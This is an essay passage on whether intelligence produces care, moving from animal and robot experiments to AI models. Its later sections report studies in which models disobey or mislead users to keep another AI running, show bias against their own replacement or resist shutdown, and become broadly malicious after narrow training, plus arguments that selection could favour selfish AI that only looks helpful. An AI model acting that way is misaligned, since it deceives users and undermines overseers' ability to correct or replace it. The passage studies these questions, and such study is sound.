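In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that Belyaev's foxes descended from stock on Canadian fur farms, where breeders had been selecting foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some of those farmed foxes were already tame or had the white patches that later became famous as effects of the Siberian experiment. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how quickly a wild species becomes domestic, or whether floppy ears and spotted coats automatically accompany tameness. The criticism weakens the comparison between the tame and aggressive lines less, because both came from farmed foxes.

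The foxes were selected for how they responded to a human hand, which is a more serious limitation for the question of care. A tame fox enjoys company and is not easily frightened, but it may have little or no interest in a person's welfare.

### Switching parental behaviour on and off

Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while fathers and most females groom them and carry them back to the nest. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues traced much of this difference to a group of neurons in the medial preoptic area, at the base of the forebrain, that produce the signalling molecule galanin. Destroying these neurons made both males and females much worse parents. When the researchers used light to activate the neurons in virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and groomed them instead.

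The change was too quick for the mouse to have become more intelligent. With the same memory and ability to find its way around, it could be dangerous to a pup or gentle with it depending on the activity of a small group of cells. In 2018 Johannes Kohl and colleagues stimulated different branches of these neurons. Stimulating one branch increased grooming. Stimulating another made mice cross a barrier more often to reach pups, but didn't change how they treated the pups. The drive to reach a pup and the act of looking after it therefore depend on partly different connections. Crossing the barrier doesn't show whether a mouse wants the pup to be well or only wants to be near it.

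In octopuses, the same glands control both brooding and early death. In 1977, Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, two small glands near the eyes, from brooding females. They left their eggs, started eating again, gained weight and lived much longer. Because removing the glands can postpone a mother's early death, that death is evidently not just the result of a worn-out body. The surgery also ended the females' care for their eggs without taking away the abilities they needed to survive, such as feeding themselves.

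The animal experiments make it hard to believe that intelligence and caring behaviour are the same thing. Changing brain size directly also avoids a problem with comparative studies, where parental investment or diet may have changed both brain size and care. But every animal in the experiments had parents, so biological ancestry did not vary. In the earlier equation for care, the guppy experiments concern b + d, the total effect of intelligence in something with biological ancestry. The galanin neurons contribute to e, the care that ancestry brings at any level of intelligence. Light can make a virgin male mouse gentle only because selection on generations of mouse parents had already produced the circuit that the light activates.

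### Robots that have no relatives

Simulations can remove kinship without changing anything else. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) evolved groups of eight small wheeled robots in a simulated arena with eight pieces of food. A robot earned points by pushing a piece to a white wall. It could then keep the points (c) or give them up so that the other seven robots shared a larger reward (b).

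Each robot had six sensors and a neural network with 33 connections. Two outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot shared. The strength of each connection was a "gene" that began at a random value. Robots that earned more points were more likely to pass on their genes, with occasional mutations. Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. Breeding real robots for that long would be impractical, but the same team had earlier put evolved networks into real robots, which behaved much as they had in simulation.

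The researchers set relatedness by cloning robots. In a group with six copies of one robot and one each of two others, there are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to pick a robot and then a companion. In 6 × 5 = 30 of these, the two are clones, so relatedness is 30 ÷ 56, or about 0.54. The table gives relatedness for all five kinds of group, ignoring a tiny correction for clones in the wider population.

| Robots in the group | Chance that a companion is a clone |
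|---|---|
| 8 unrelated | 0 |
| 3, 3 and 2 copies | 14 ÷ 56 = 0.25 |
| 6, 1 and 1 copies | 30 ÷ 56 = 0.54 |
| 7 and 1 copies | 42 ÷ 56 = 0.75 |
| 8 copies | 1 |

They combined these with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread when r is greater than c ÷ b. In every case where r was higher than this ratio, robots ended up sharing nearly all their food, and where it was lower, they shared almost none. Where the two were equal, average sharing stayed near its starting level of one half, but individual populations drifted far above or below it, as expected if selection favours neither choice.

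Even at the lowest ratio, 0.01, where a robot could give the group 100 points by giving up one, unrelated robots evolved to share almost nothing. A group whose members all shared would have been much better off. Sharing failed to evolve because the points went to companions that were no more likely than average to carry genes for it. Robots became much better at collecting food over the generations, but among unrelated robots this skill benefited only the robot that had it.

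Waibel and colleagues also checked whether Hamilton's rule had worked only because their robots were genetically simple. They introduced mutations into evolved robots and found that about 59% of the time, a mutation's effect depended on which version of another gene the robot had. Many mutations also had large effects, whereas simple models usually assume small ones. The rule still held. But each act of sharing had the same effect on the robots' points, whoever else was sharing. Researchers agree that the classical rule works under this condition, so the experiment does not settle the dispute about more complicated kinds of help.

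Robots can also work together when their interests coincide. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes a related experiment in which robots pushed tokens to a wall. One robot could push a small token, but a large one needed at least two. With only large tokens in the arena, robots evolved to cooperate in pushing them. When both kinds were available, related robots still cooperated on the large tokens, although this left them somewhat worse off individually. Unrelated robots went for the small tokens because, according to *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, a small token rewarded only the robot that pushed it.

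### Adding memory without kinship

A robot with 33 connections is hardly intelligent, and unrelated robots might help one another if they were slightly more intelligent. André and Nolfi (2016) tested a similar idea in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*. Their simulated robots foraged in pairs, and occasionally one got stuck. The stuck robot eventually came free by itself, but it came free five times faster if its partner stopped foraging and waited beside it.

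The researchers first evolved robots without memory, pairing each robot with a clone in ten populations and with a random, unrelated robot in ten others. Both kinds learned to forage. Clones evolved to help, at an average rate of 0.15, compared with 0.04 when the partner was invisible and they could help only by accident. Unrelated robots helped at a rate of 0.006, well below the accidental rate, so they were avoiding partners in trouble.

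André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots an extra input that recorded how often their partner had helped them. A robot could now repay help, which is the basis of tit-for-tat. After 2,000 generations, helping was still rare, and robots did not help a generous partner more than a selfish one.

Reciprocity did not evolve on its own because robots that had only partly evolved it did badly. Some became so attracted to their partners that they neglected to eat, and others bumped into their partners and could not get away. Turning a selfish robot into a good reciprocator took at least 15 separate mutations, and the early ones brought no benefit in a population where no other robots reciprocated. However, André and Nolfi bred a good reciprocator by rewarding robots directly for repaying help. When they kept adding copies of it to selfish populations, reciprocity survived and helping became fairly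 common.

This is good evidence that extra ability is not enough by itself to produce helping, though the extra ability was very small. A robot that could reason about its partner's likely response might work out in one step what took evolution 15 mutations. Even then, its help would be instrumental, like that of the students who cooperated more when the game was likely to go on. Reciprocity also failed to evolve when André and Nolfi paired robots with a clone half the time for 1,000 generations and then only with unrelated robots for another 1,000.

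In a further test, ten populations began with robots that always helped a partner in need, each paired with unrelated robots. Helping quickly disappeared because robots that helped left fewer copies of themselves. Without reproduction, the helpful robots would have stayed as they were. Removing only kinship therefore has a very different effect from removing both kinship and reproduction, so we cannot use an experiment that sets only relatedness to zero to predict how an agent outside natural selection will behave.

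### Digital parents that can starve

In both robot experiments, the researchers decided how many points each action earned. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, came closer to natural conditions by using no points. They put 2,000 agents with random neural networks on a 100-by-100 grid where plants grow. Agents lose energy over time and lose more when they act. Eating a plant restores 20 units, and an agent dies if its energy falls below zero. An agent with at least 85 units can use 30 to produce a slightly mutated copy of itself. Agents can also pass one plant's worth of energy to a neighbour, which does nothing for the giver's own survival.

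Young agents cannot reproduce. In some runs, the researchers made life harder for them, for example by halving the energy they got from each plant. Agents evolved to feed others more in worlds where being fed lengthened a young agent's life more, and they gave more of this food to their own offspring. However, the benefit of being fed accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between runs in the amount of feeding (measured on a logarithmic scale).

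Taylor-Davies and colleagues then weakened kinship in two ways. Removing the signal that identified an agent's own infants weakened the link between benefit and feeding. The link weakened even more when they kept the signal but had infants appear at random locations instead of beside their parents. Parents that rarely meet their offspring have little opportunity to feed them, so where animals live may matter more than whether they can recognise relatives.

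The agents had no memory and could not learn during their lives, so this is another case of care-like behaviour without much intelligence. Only kin structure varied between runs. The experiment supports the idea that the four conditions can produce parental feeding even when nobody rewards it, but because reproduction, hunger and death were present in every run, it does not show which of those three are necessary.

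### Kinship as a number in a reward

Learning agents can cooperate as Hamilton's rule predicts without reproducing at all. In Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, 64 agents play a prisoner's dilemma with one another and learn by trial and error which action brings more reward. Each has a "genotype" of six genes with two possible versions of each, and no two agents are the same. An agent's reward is

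own payoff + h × partner's payoff

where h is the proportion of genes that the two have in common. Cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, so it changes the agent's reward by hb − c. Agents learned to cooperate with partners for which h was greater than c ÷ b. When the researchers removed the partner's payoff from the reward, all the agents defected.

The similarity to Hamilton's rule is partly superficial. Hamilton's r counts only genetic similarity above the population average, while h counts all of it. Two of these agents picked at random share about half their genes, so h is about 0.5 although r is about zero. If c is 1 and b is 3, such an agent will help a typical stranger, which natural selection would not favour. Kinship also didn't make these agents cooperate in the way it did the robots, because the researchers wrote a concern for the partner's payoff into the reward and the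 agents learned to act on it. The researchers could have replaced h with any other number, including the same number for everyone.

*Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes this freedom explicit by defining the relatedness of two agents from their tasks and goals. The result is hopeful for the idea that machines could care without having ancestors, since designers can get helpful behaviour by specifying it. But it provides little evidence about whether helpfulness would arise unprompted. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) has the same limitation. It is a simulation in which language models play agents with moral dispositions ranging from selfish to universally kind. Selfish agents did worst in every setting, but the researchers had assigned the dispositions in advance.

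In all these simulations, "altruism" refers to what an agent does. A robot gives away its points when one output of its network is above a threshold, and nothing in the robot represents how its companions are doing. The definition of care requires more, because an agent that wants another to do well should look for a new way to help when the usual one fails.

### A crossed experiment

A better experiment would vary ability, reproduction, kinship, metabolism and death independently, and would test for care, not just for a fixed helpful action. The grid world of Taylor-Davies and colleagues would be a good starting point because its program already has separate rules for reproduction, energy and death.

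- Ability: agents would have small, medium or large networks, the larger ones with memory and the capacity to learn. Puzzles that involve no other agent would confirm that the larger networks really are more capable.
- Reproduction: agents would either copy themselves or belong to a fixed set that a training algorithm improves.
- Kin structure: young agents would appear either beside their parents or at random, with no signal of who is related to whom.
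- Energy: acting would either use up energy or cost nothing.
- Mortality: agents would either die or last for the whole run.

Agents that never reproduce have no kin, so without reproduction only metabolism and death can vary, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 settings. With reproduction, kinship can vary too, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Testing these 12 settings at three levels of ability makes 36 combinations, and 20 runs of each would make 720, not many more than the 500 populations that Waibel and colleagues evolved. Worlds in which agents reproduce but never die would have to grow to avoid filling up.

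After evolution or training, the researchers would freeze the networks and test each agent with a trapped stranger it would never meet again. The agent would lose something by freeing the stranger and gain nothing in return. The method of freeing the stranger would change from trial to trial and would sometimes be new to the agent. In control trials, the stranger would already be free, so that agents that operate gates whether or not anyone is trapped would not count as helpful.

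The results would separate two quantities that no comparison of animals can separate. The table gives invented figures for the proportion of trials in which agents help when all four conditions are present and when none are.

| | Low ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | 20% | 60% |
| None of them, if ability helps only through the conditions | 5% | 5% |
| None of them, if ability produces care by itself | 5% | 45% |

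In both cases, high ability adds 40 percentage points when the conditions are present. Without them, it adds nothing in one case, so in the equation for care b is 0 and d is 40. In the other, it still adds 40 points, so b is 40 and d is 0. The intermediate combinations would show which conditions cause any difference.

The hardest choice is what to reward in agents that do not reproduce. An untrained network has no ability to test, so the agents must be trained to do something. Rewarding them only for their own food might make them selfish, while rewarding them for one another's food would build in the care that the experiment is testing for. One solution is to give different agents positive, zero or negative weights on their companions' success, much as Rosseau and colleagues used h. If intelligence produced care by itself, even agents with negative weights should become more helpful as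 their ability increased, whereas if ability only helped agents act on their weights, they would become better at harming others.

A negative result would be weak evidence against a link between intelligence and care, because someone who thinks that care appears only at a human level of understanding would not expect it in a grid world. A positive result would be harder to dismiss. If capable agents with no parents, no relatives and no reward for helping began to free strangers to their own disadvantage, using methods they had never practised, intelligence itself would be the most likely explanation.

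## Engineered AI: which of the four conditions it lacks

Today's AI systems are far more capable than the agents in a grid world, and they have no biological ancestors. But they are not a clean test of whether intelligence without biological ancestry comes with care, because they have something that resembles each of the four conditions, and they learned much of what they know from people, whose ancestors were subject to all four.

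Most of these systems are large language models. Developers train a neural network to predict text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another.

### Reproduction: copies, successors and products

In animals, reproduction combines copying, variation and selection. Parents have young that resemble them with small random differences, and some leave more young than others. In AI development these processes are separate. A company can copy a model's weights exactly and run thousands of copies at once, but this produces no variation for selection to act on. Training a successor produces plenty, but engineers plan much of it and borrow ideas from rival companies. People decide which models to build and release, and a company can withdraw those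 that sell badly. As Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?*, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

An AI model also has no young to look after. A hen that neglects her chicks leaves fewer descendants, but a company would train a language model's successor even if the model were indifferent to it.

### Kinship: identical weights

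Hamilton's rule usually does not apply to copies of a model, even though their identical weights make them look like the closest possible kin. It would apply only if helping changed how many copies there were. Suppose one copy of a customer-service model gives up computing time so that another can finish its work. The next day the company runs as many copies as it has customers for, with the same weights as before, so the help has not made any disposition more common.

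In the food-sharing simulations, even groups of identical robots needed many generations of selection before they shared nearly all their food. Being identical allowed selection to favour helping, but did not give the robots a motive to help. Developers could apply similar selection to AI models by keeping only those whose copies worked well in teams.

An experiment with today's models supports this reasoning. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 AI agents that had to reach joint decisions. Each group contained several copies of each of three to five models. In one game the agents elected a leader, and in another they voted repeatedly on which agent to remove. Each group succeeded or failed as a whole, so no agent gained by siding with other copies of its model. The researchers identified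 clusters of agents that tended to follow one another's votes, then scored how well the clusters matched the models, from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

| What the agents saw | Match between clusters and models or labels |
|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Each agent's true model family | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled, false model families | 0.18 to 0.69 |

Copies of the same model hardly sided with one another when they had no labels. When the labels were false, the groups split by label rather than by actual model. Colour labels had the same effect as family names. The splits also made groups less likely to reach a decision, which happened in 81% of runs with labels and 96% of runs without them.

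People also follow signs of kinship, as the adults who grew up together on kibbutzim did. Those signs were reliable among their ancestors, but no language model has a history in which colour labels marked its relatives. A closer parallel is the psychologist Henri Tajfel's finding that people favour members of their own group even when the grouping is arbitrary. Language models could have learned this habit from human writing.

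Favouritism towards a model's own family is sometimes weaker. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models gave in to a majority. The rate was 13.3% when the majority had no label, 17.4% when the model learned that the majority were AIs like itself and not humans, and 16.4% when they were from its own model family. The increase to 16.4% could be due to chance. In a comparable study of people, belonging to the same group as the majority raised the rate from 32% to 58%.

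Models will also protect an AI system that is not a copy of themselves. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where another AI system faced shutdown. Without being asked to protect it, all eight sometimes disobeyed or misled their users to keep it running, at rates of up to 99%. They did so more for systems that had cooperated with them, but they also protected uncooperative ones.

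Fortune (2026) reported several explanations from the researchers: patterns learned from human data, a general aversion to harming others, or "something resembling AI solidarity". A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), tested for solidarity by replacing the AI system with a human employee who was about to be fired. The four models protected the human about as much as the AI. This result is evidence against a special loyalty to other AIs, but it fits both of the other explanations.

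If protecting a colleague is a sign of care, the replication also gives little support to the idea that intelligence leads to care. Among five Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the smaller ones tended to protect others more, although the trend was uneven. The smaller models may have learned less from their safety training, or been worse at detecting tests.

### Metabolism: energy that someone else pays for

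A language model uses electricity to answer a question, but the developer or customer pays for it, and the model has no reserve that runs down as an animal's does when it gives away food. Chips and power are scarce, and a company may limit how much computing a model can use, but a long and patient answer to a stranger still uses up nothing the model needs. The model therefore lacks one of the main reasons animals have to be selfish. Its patience is also weak evidence of care, since an animal's help is most convincing when the animal gives something up.

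Energy is one of several limits that shape how animals think. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that human intelligence gets its character from limited time, computation and communication. All animals face these limits, but machines don't have to.

- Time: a person has less than a million hours in which to learn, and cannot wait for thousands of examples before learning to recognise a tiger. People therefore need strong built-in expectations about the world. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned from over 400 billion words and word fragments, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.
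- Computation: a person has one brain of fixed capacity, so people break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a booklet. A computer with a gigantic table of solutions never needs more than 20.
- Communication: nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. People rely on language, teaching and institutions to pass on what they know, whereas engineers can copy what one machine has learned straight to another.

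Griffiths was writing about intelligence, but the same limits also affect care. A child depends for years on adults who are willing to feed and teach it. A new copy of an AI model can do everything the original can from the moment it starts, so it never depends on anyone's patience.

He also expected that machines without these limits might lack some familiar features of human thought. Language models only partly fit this expectation. They learn from far more text than anyone could read, yet agents like those in the voting games communicate in ordinary sentences. They learned to do so from people, who needed language because their ability to communicate is limited.

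### Death: shutdown and replacement

Death is permanent for an animal. Switching off a server stops the copies of a model running on it, but the company still has the weights and can start the same model again. Withdrawing a model from service is also reversible if someone keeps the weights. The closest equivalent to death would be deleting every copy of the weights. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger might not be so bad for a system that could first pass on what it had learned to another copy of itself.

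Animals fear death because ancestors that avoided danger left more descendants. Language models have no such ancestors, so this evolutionary explanation gives no reason to expect them to resist shutdown, though a system might still resist in order to finish a task. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and others reported that some AI agents resisted shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied that the agents might only have been responding to conflicting instructions.

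Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) describe this exchange in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* and try to avoid the problem by looking for inconsistency. They told a model that it was a system already in use and that a possible replacement scored up to 5 percentage points better on standard tests, then asked whether to make the switch. They also asked with the same figures but told the model it was the replacement. A model that went only by the figures would give the same answer both times. The self-preservation rate is the proportion of cases in which the model recommended keeping the current system when told it was that system, but switching when told it was the replacement.

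Of 23 models tested on 1,000 scenarios, 13 had rates above 40%. The table compares six models' rates with their scores on a graduate-level science test.

| Model | Science score | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 20% |
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | 86% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 61% |

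Ability does not predict the self-preservation rate. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than GPT-5.1 on the science questions, but its self-preservation rate was three times as high.

The bias could simply reflect caution, since replacing software is risky and a gain of 1% may not justify the risk. To check this, the researchers also asked models to judge the same cases as outsiders. The most biased models differed from the outsider's verdict mainly when they were the system facing replacement, so caution cannot be the whole explanation. Giving a model more time to reason usually reduced the bias. For one small OpenAI model, the rate of bias fell from 70% with little reasoning to 38% with a lot. But some models' reasoning included statements that they were probably being tested, which may have affected their answers.

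Role-play is harder to rule out, because a model may argue for whichever system the prompt calls "you". Migliarini and colleagues accept that their test measures choices and not motives. A low rate is also ambiguous. When they used real names and test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse scores, so it may have been deferential. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. It seems to favor its own product family, but the researchers could not tell whether this came from training text about product families or from deliberate tuning.

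Which AI system a model favours as itself can depend on a single line of text. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match the names of AI systems with good and bad words. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of answers. GPT-4o showed no preference when the researchers reached it through a programming interface that did not tell it which model it was. When they added a line identifying it as ChatGPT, it favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of answers, and when the line identified it as Gemini, it favoured Gemini in more than 99%. Models also favoured an invented system called Kingo after reading that they were Kingo.

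Lehr and colleagues considered two other explanations. If seeing a name made a model favour it, "You are not ChatGPT" should have had the same effect as "You are ChatGPT", but it often had the opposite effect. If the models were only acting a part, an instruction to be neutral should have changed their behaviour, but Gemini's bias stayed the same. The second test is less convincing, because a model might follow an instruction about who it is more closely than one about being fair. Either way, the preference is unlike an animal's instinct to survive, which no sentence could redirect from its own body to another animal's.

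### Whether AI will come under natural selection

Present models may lack an evolutionary history, but their successors could acquire one. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that they will, using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three when companies keep, copy and modify the ones that do best in the market. Selection usually favours selfishness, and Hendrycks thinks the exceptions, such as kinship and reciprocity, are unlikely to apply to AIs superior to humans in every way. He therefore expects selfish and power-seeking systems to outcompete others.

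Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs also meet the three conditions. Breeders chose which dogs had puppies, often favoring gentle, obedient ones, and people killed or refused to breed many that attacked humans. Such selection produces whatever the breeder wants, as it did with the Siberian foxes. So far, people also decide which AI systems to copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated. They add that a domesticated system can still be dangerous, since an army could select AI for its ability to kill, as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting.

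Competition between companies might still produce systems that nobody wants. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite commercial pressure because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many uses and even its developers do not understand its inner workings. But breeders shaped dogs and wheat for thousands of years without understanding genes.

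A clever system might also work out what its selectors want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the system is already selfish, and so does not explain how the selfishness began. Their answer is sound for deliberate deception, but selectors who can judge only by appearances may favour a selfish system that happens to look helpful without trying to deceive anyone.

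Both sides agree that if AI systems began copying themselves without human control and competing for computing power, they would be like feral domestic animals, and selection could favour the most selfish. Boudry and Friederich doubt that such selection would last, since very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead.

### When dependence on people favours helpful AI

Some AI systems could fall between domesticated and wild, competing to multiply but still needing people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this situation. Copies of an AI system share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop them all at once, and they may then need people to restart them. If people restore the copies that have been helpful and leave the others switched off, helping works as insurance against such a fault.

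In the model, each copy either uses all its resources to multiply or gives up a fraction c of them to help people. A general failure happens in a fraction p of cycles, where a cycle is the time it takes to train and release a new version. Suppose first that people always recognise the helpful copies and that AI cannot restore itself. If a fraction f of a system's copies help, only that fraction comes back after a failure. In a normal cycle, helping multiplies the system's growth by 1 − cf. The systems that grow most in the long run are those with the highest value of

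p × log(f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − cf)

which is greatest when f = p ÷ c (or when f = 1, if p is larger than c). With failures in 5% of cycles and a cost of 10%, the best fraction is one half. A system with no helpful copies grows faster until the first failure, which destroys it.

People make mistakes, and AI systems may be able to recover without them. Let s be the chance that people judge a copy correctly, and h the system's ability to restore itself, as a proportion of people's ability to restore it. The fraction that helps is then

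f = p ÷ c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) ÷ (2s − 1)

or zero if the result is negative. The table uses the same 5% and 10% as before.

| Chance that people judge correctly (s) | AI's ability to restore itself (h) | Fraction that helps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 24% |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 2.5% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |

Selection stops favouring help well before AI can restore itself as well as people can. Even when AI depends completely on people, selection stops favouring help if people misjudge more than about a quarter of copies.

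People can do better by rewarding helpful copies in normal times as well, for example with more computing power. If the reward is worth a fraction B of a copy's normal growth, selection favours help from every copy when

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

Lo and Zhao note that this resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's judgment in place of relatedness. If people reward every AI system equally, selection favours the ones that do nothing in return, no matter how much the systems as a group depend on people.

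Several things can undermine the arrangement. If AI systems need few enough resources to build their own means of recovery, selection switches abruptly from favouring systems that help people to favouring systems that build those means. If the number of copies grows faster than people's ability to restore them, each copy can expect less from people and so has less to gain by helping them. Judging AI systems also takes effort, and people who leave it to others still get much of the benefit, so too few may do it. When inspectors make mistakes, heavy penalties for unhelpful systems can favour systems that only look helpful over those that are.

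Selection may also favour some help, but not enough for people to survive. In simulations by Lo and Zhao, the human population needed about a third of AI activity to be helpful once AI became very common. They ran the simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of failures, and the helpful fraction rose above this level within ten human generations in 52% of runs. An AI population that cannot restore itself is safer, because it needs people's help to recover and would lose that help if it drove down their numbers.

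These results are conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows how often such failures will happen or how well people will judge. Lo and Zhao also define a helpful copy by what it does, so it need not care about anyone. But animals probably came to care through selection on helpful behaviour, and many cycles of such selection might give AI systems similar motives. That would take time, since in examples a mostly helpful population adjusting to new conditions took between 600 and 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come close to the level of help that selection favoured.

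### Why language models are not a clean test

Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to behave considerately. A model that comforts a grieving user may be producing what a kind person would write, and one that argues against its own replacement may be producing what a frightened employee would write.

Differences between developers suggest that training strongly affects how cooperative a model is. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in economic games. Anthropic's four leading models scored between 69% and 71.5% on cooperation, while OpenAI's two newest small models scored between 1.5% and 6.3%. The developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than model size, reasoning ability or generation did. If intelligence alone produced care, one would expect ability to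 matter more than the developer.

Later training does not explain everything, however. The replication of the work on protecting other AI systems also tested one small model, OLMo 3, at three successive stages of training. The total rate of protective misbehaviour hardly changed (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%), although its form did. The model already showed the tendency at the earliest stage the researchers could test, after it had learned from a vast amount of human writing.

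Some of what ancestry gave people has probably reached language models through the human writing they were trained on. We therefore can't use a model's kindness, or its resistance to replacement, to estimate b in the earlier equation, the care that intelligence brings by itself.

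## Opposing views on whether AI would care without being evolved

Neither animals nor today's AI models can show how intelligence affects care in something without biological ancestry, so people who disagree about this argue mostly from what they know about evolution and AI training.

### Kindness as an accident of human ancestry

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think kindness is very unlikely to appear in an AI unprompted, because human kindness depended on details of our ancestry that AI training does not repeat. *Human Values Are Contingent* (2025), an online supplement to their book, begins with the wince most people give when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. It traces the wince to tribal politics, in which our ancestors needed to predict who would help them and who would betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but our ancestors had similar ones, so they could use their own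 as a template by imagining being someone else and noticing what they would think. They could not fully separate what they imagined from their own feelings, so picturing another person's pain hurt a little.

An AI does not start with a humanlike brain, so it cannot understand people by using itself as a model. It has to learn about them as it would about anything else unlike itself. It can learn that stubbing a toe hurts people without having toes or feeling anything.

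In a companion piece, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the small size of the human genome also mattered. It has about 3 billion bases, each storing two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. That is too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe, and our ancestors had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to work this out. Genes for being a real friend were a simple way to make an animal look like a good friend, and natural selection strongly favours simple solutions.

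Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. For each batch of text, a program calculates how a small change to each parameter would have affected the network's predictions, then adjusts all the parameters to improve the predictions. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the human genome. A network this size can store a huge number of separate patterns about what friendly people say, so it can more easily seem friendly without being friendly.

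Yudkowsky and Soares also think that friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into general goodwill because our ancestors needed allies before they could reason explicitly about alliances. Aliens that were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might instead have evolved exact instincts about kinship, and felt nothing for anyone who was neither family nor party to an agreement with them. Yudkowsky and Soares would be sad but not shocked to find that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think an AI is much less likely than an alien to care.

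This view goes further than the argument from the four shared conditions. Lions reproduce, have relatives, get hungry and die, yet they routinely kill one another's cubs, so on this view most evolved minds would also lack our kind of goodwill. Evidence from other animals only partly supports this. Marmosets and azure-winged magpies provide food to companions unprompted, although neither has anything like human tribal politics. Shared care of the young seems to be another route to helpfulness, though nobody has shown that either species cares about outsiders.

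Language models learn from human writing, and the easiest way to predict what a kind person will write might be to become somewhat kind. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. Prediction therefore doesn't require kindness, but training might still produce it. They concede that gradient descent somewhat favors simple solutions. One general disposition may be simpler than thousands of separate patterns. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user, and it also began giving malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. Training in one narrow habit had evidently changed something more general. A general kindness might arise in the same way, although in both cases the model could just be playing a role.

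Yudkowsky and Soares also expect biologists to revise their theories of how human kindness evolved. They doubt that anyone could recreate it by training AI agents in simulated tribes, since at least one vital factor is probably still unknown. But if nobody knows which factors mattered, AI training may include at least one of them.

### Whether thinking requires values

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks no mind could cope with the real world without a rich set of values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he traces values to the fact that living things must constantly maintain and rebuild themselves. A thirsty animal looks for water, unlike a river that is drying up. Animals that kept eating poisonous berries died, and the survivors evolved internal substitutes for natural selection, such as a dislike of bitter tastes.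 Humans have a vast number of these, from hunger and pain to a sense of fairness.

Heylighen argues that such values also make thinking manageable. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of about 60 turns has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible versions. No computer could examine them all, and real life presents even more possibilities. This is his version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. An intelligent agent has to ignore nearly everything, and it needs values to pick out the few things that deserve attention.

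Heylighen thinks language models solve this problem by absorbing human values from the text they learn from. People wrote that text, so a model's most likely words also tend to be ones that people find relevant and acceptable. A model asked to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not answer "OK". Bostrom imagined an AI that turns everything, people included, into paperclips. Heylighen replies that a language model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. But he also thinks that language models have no drives of their own. A model does nothing to keep its electricity on, and no prompt is good or bad for it.

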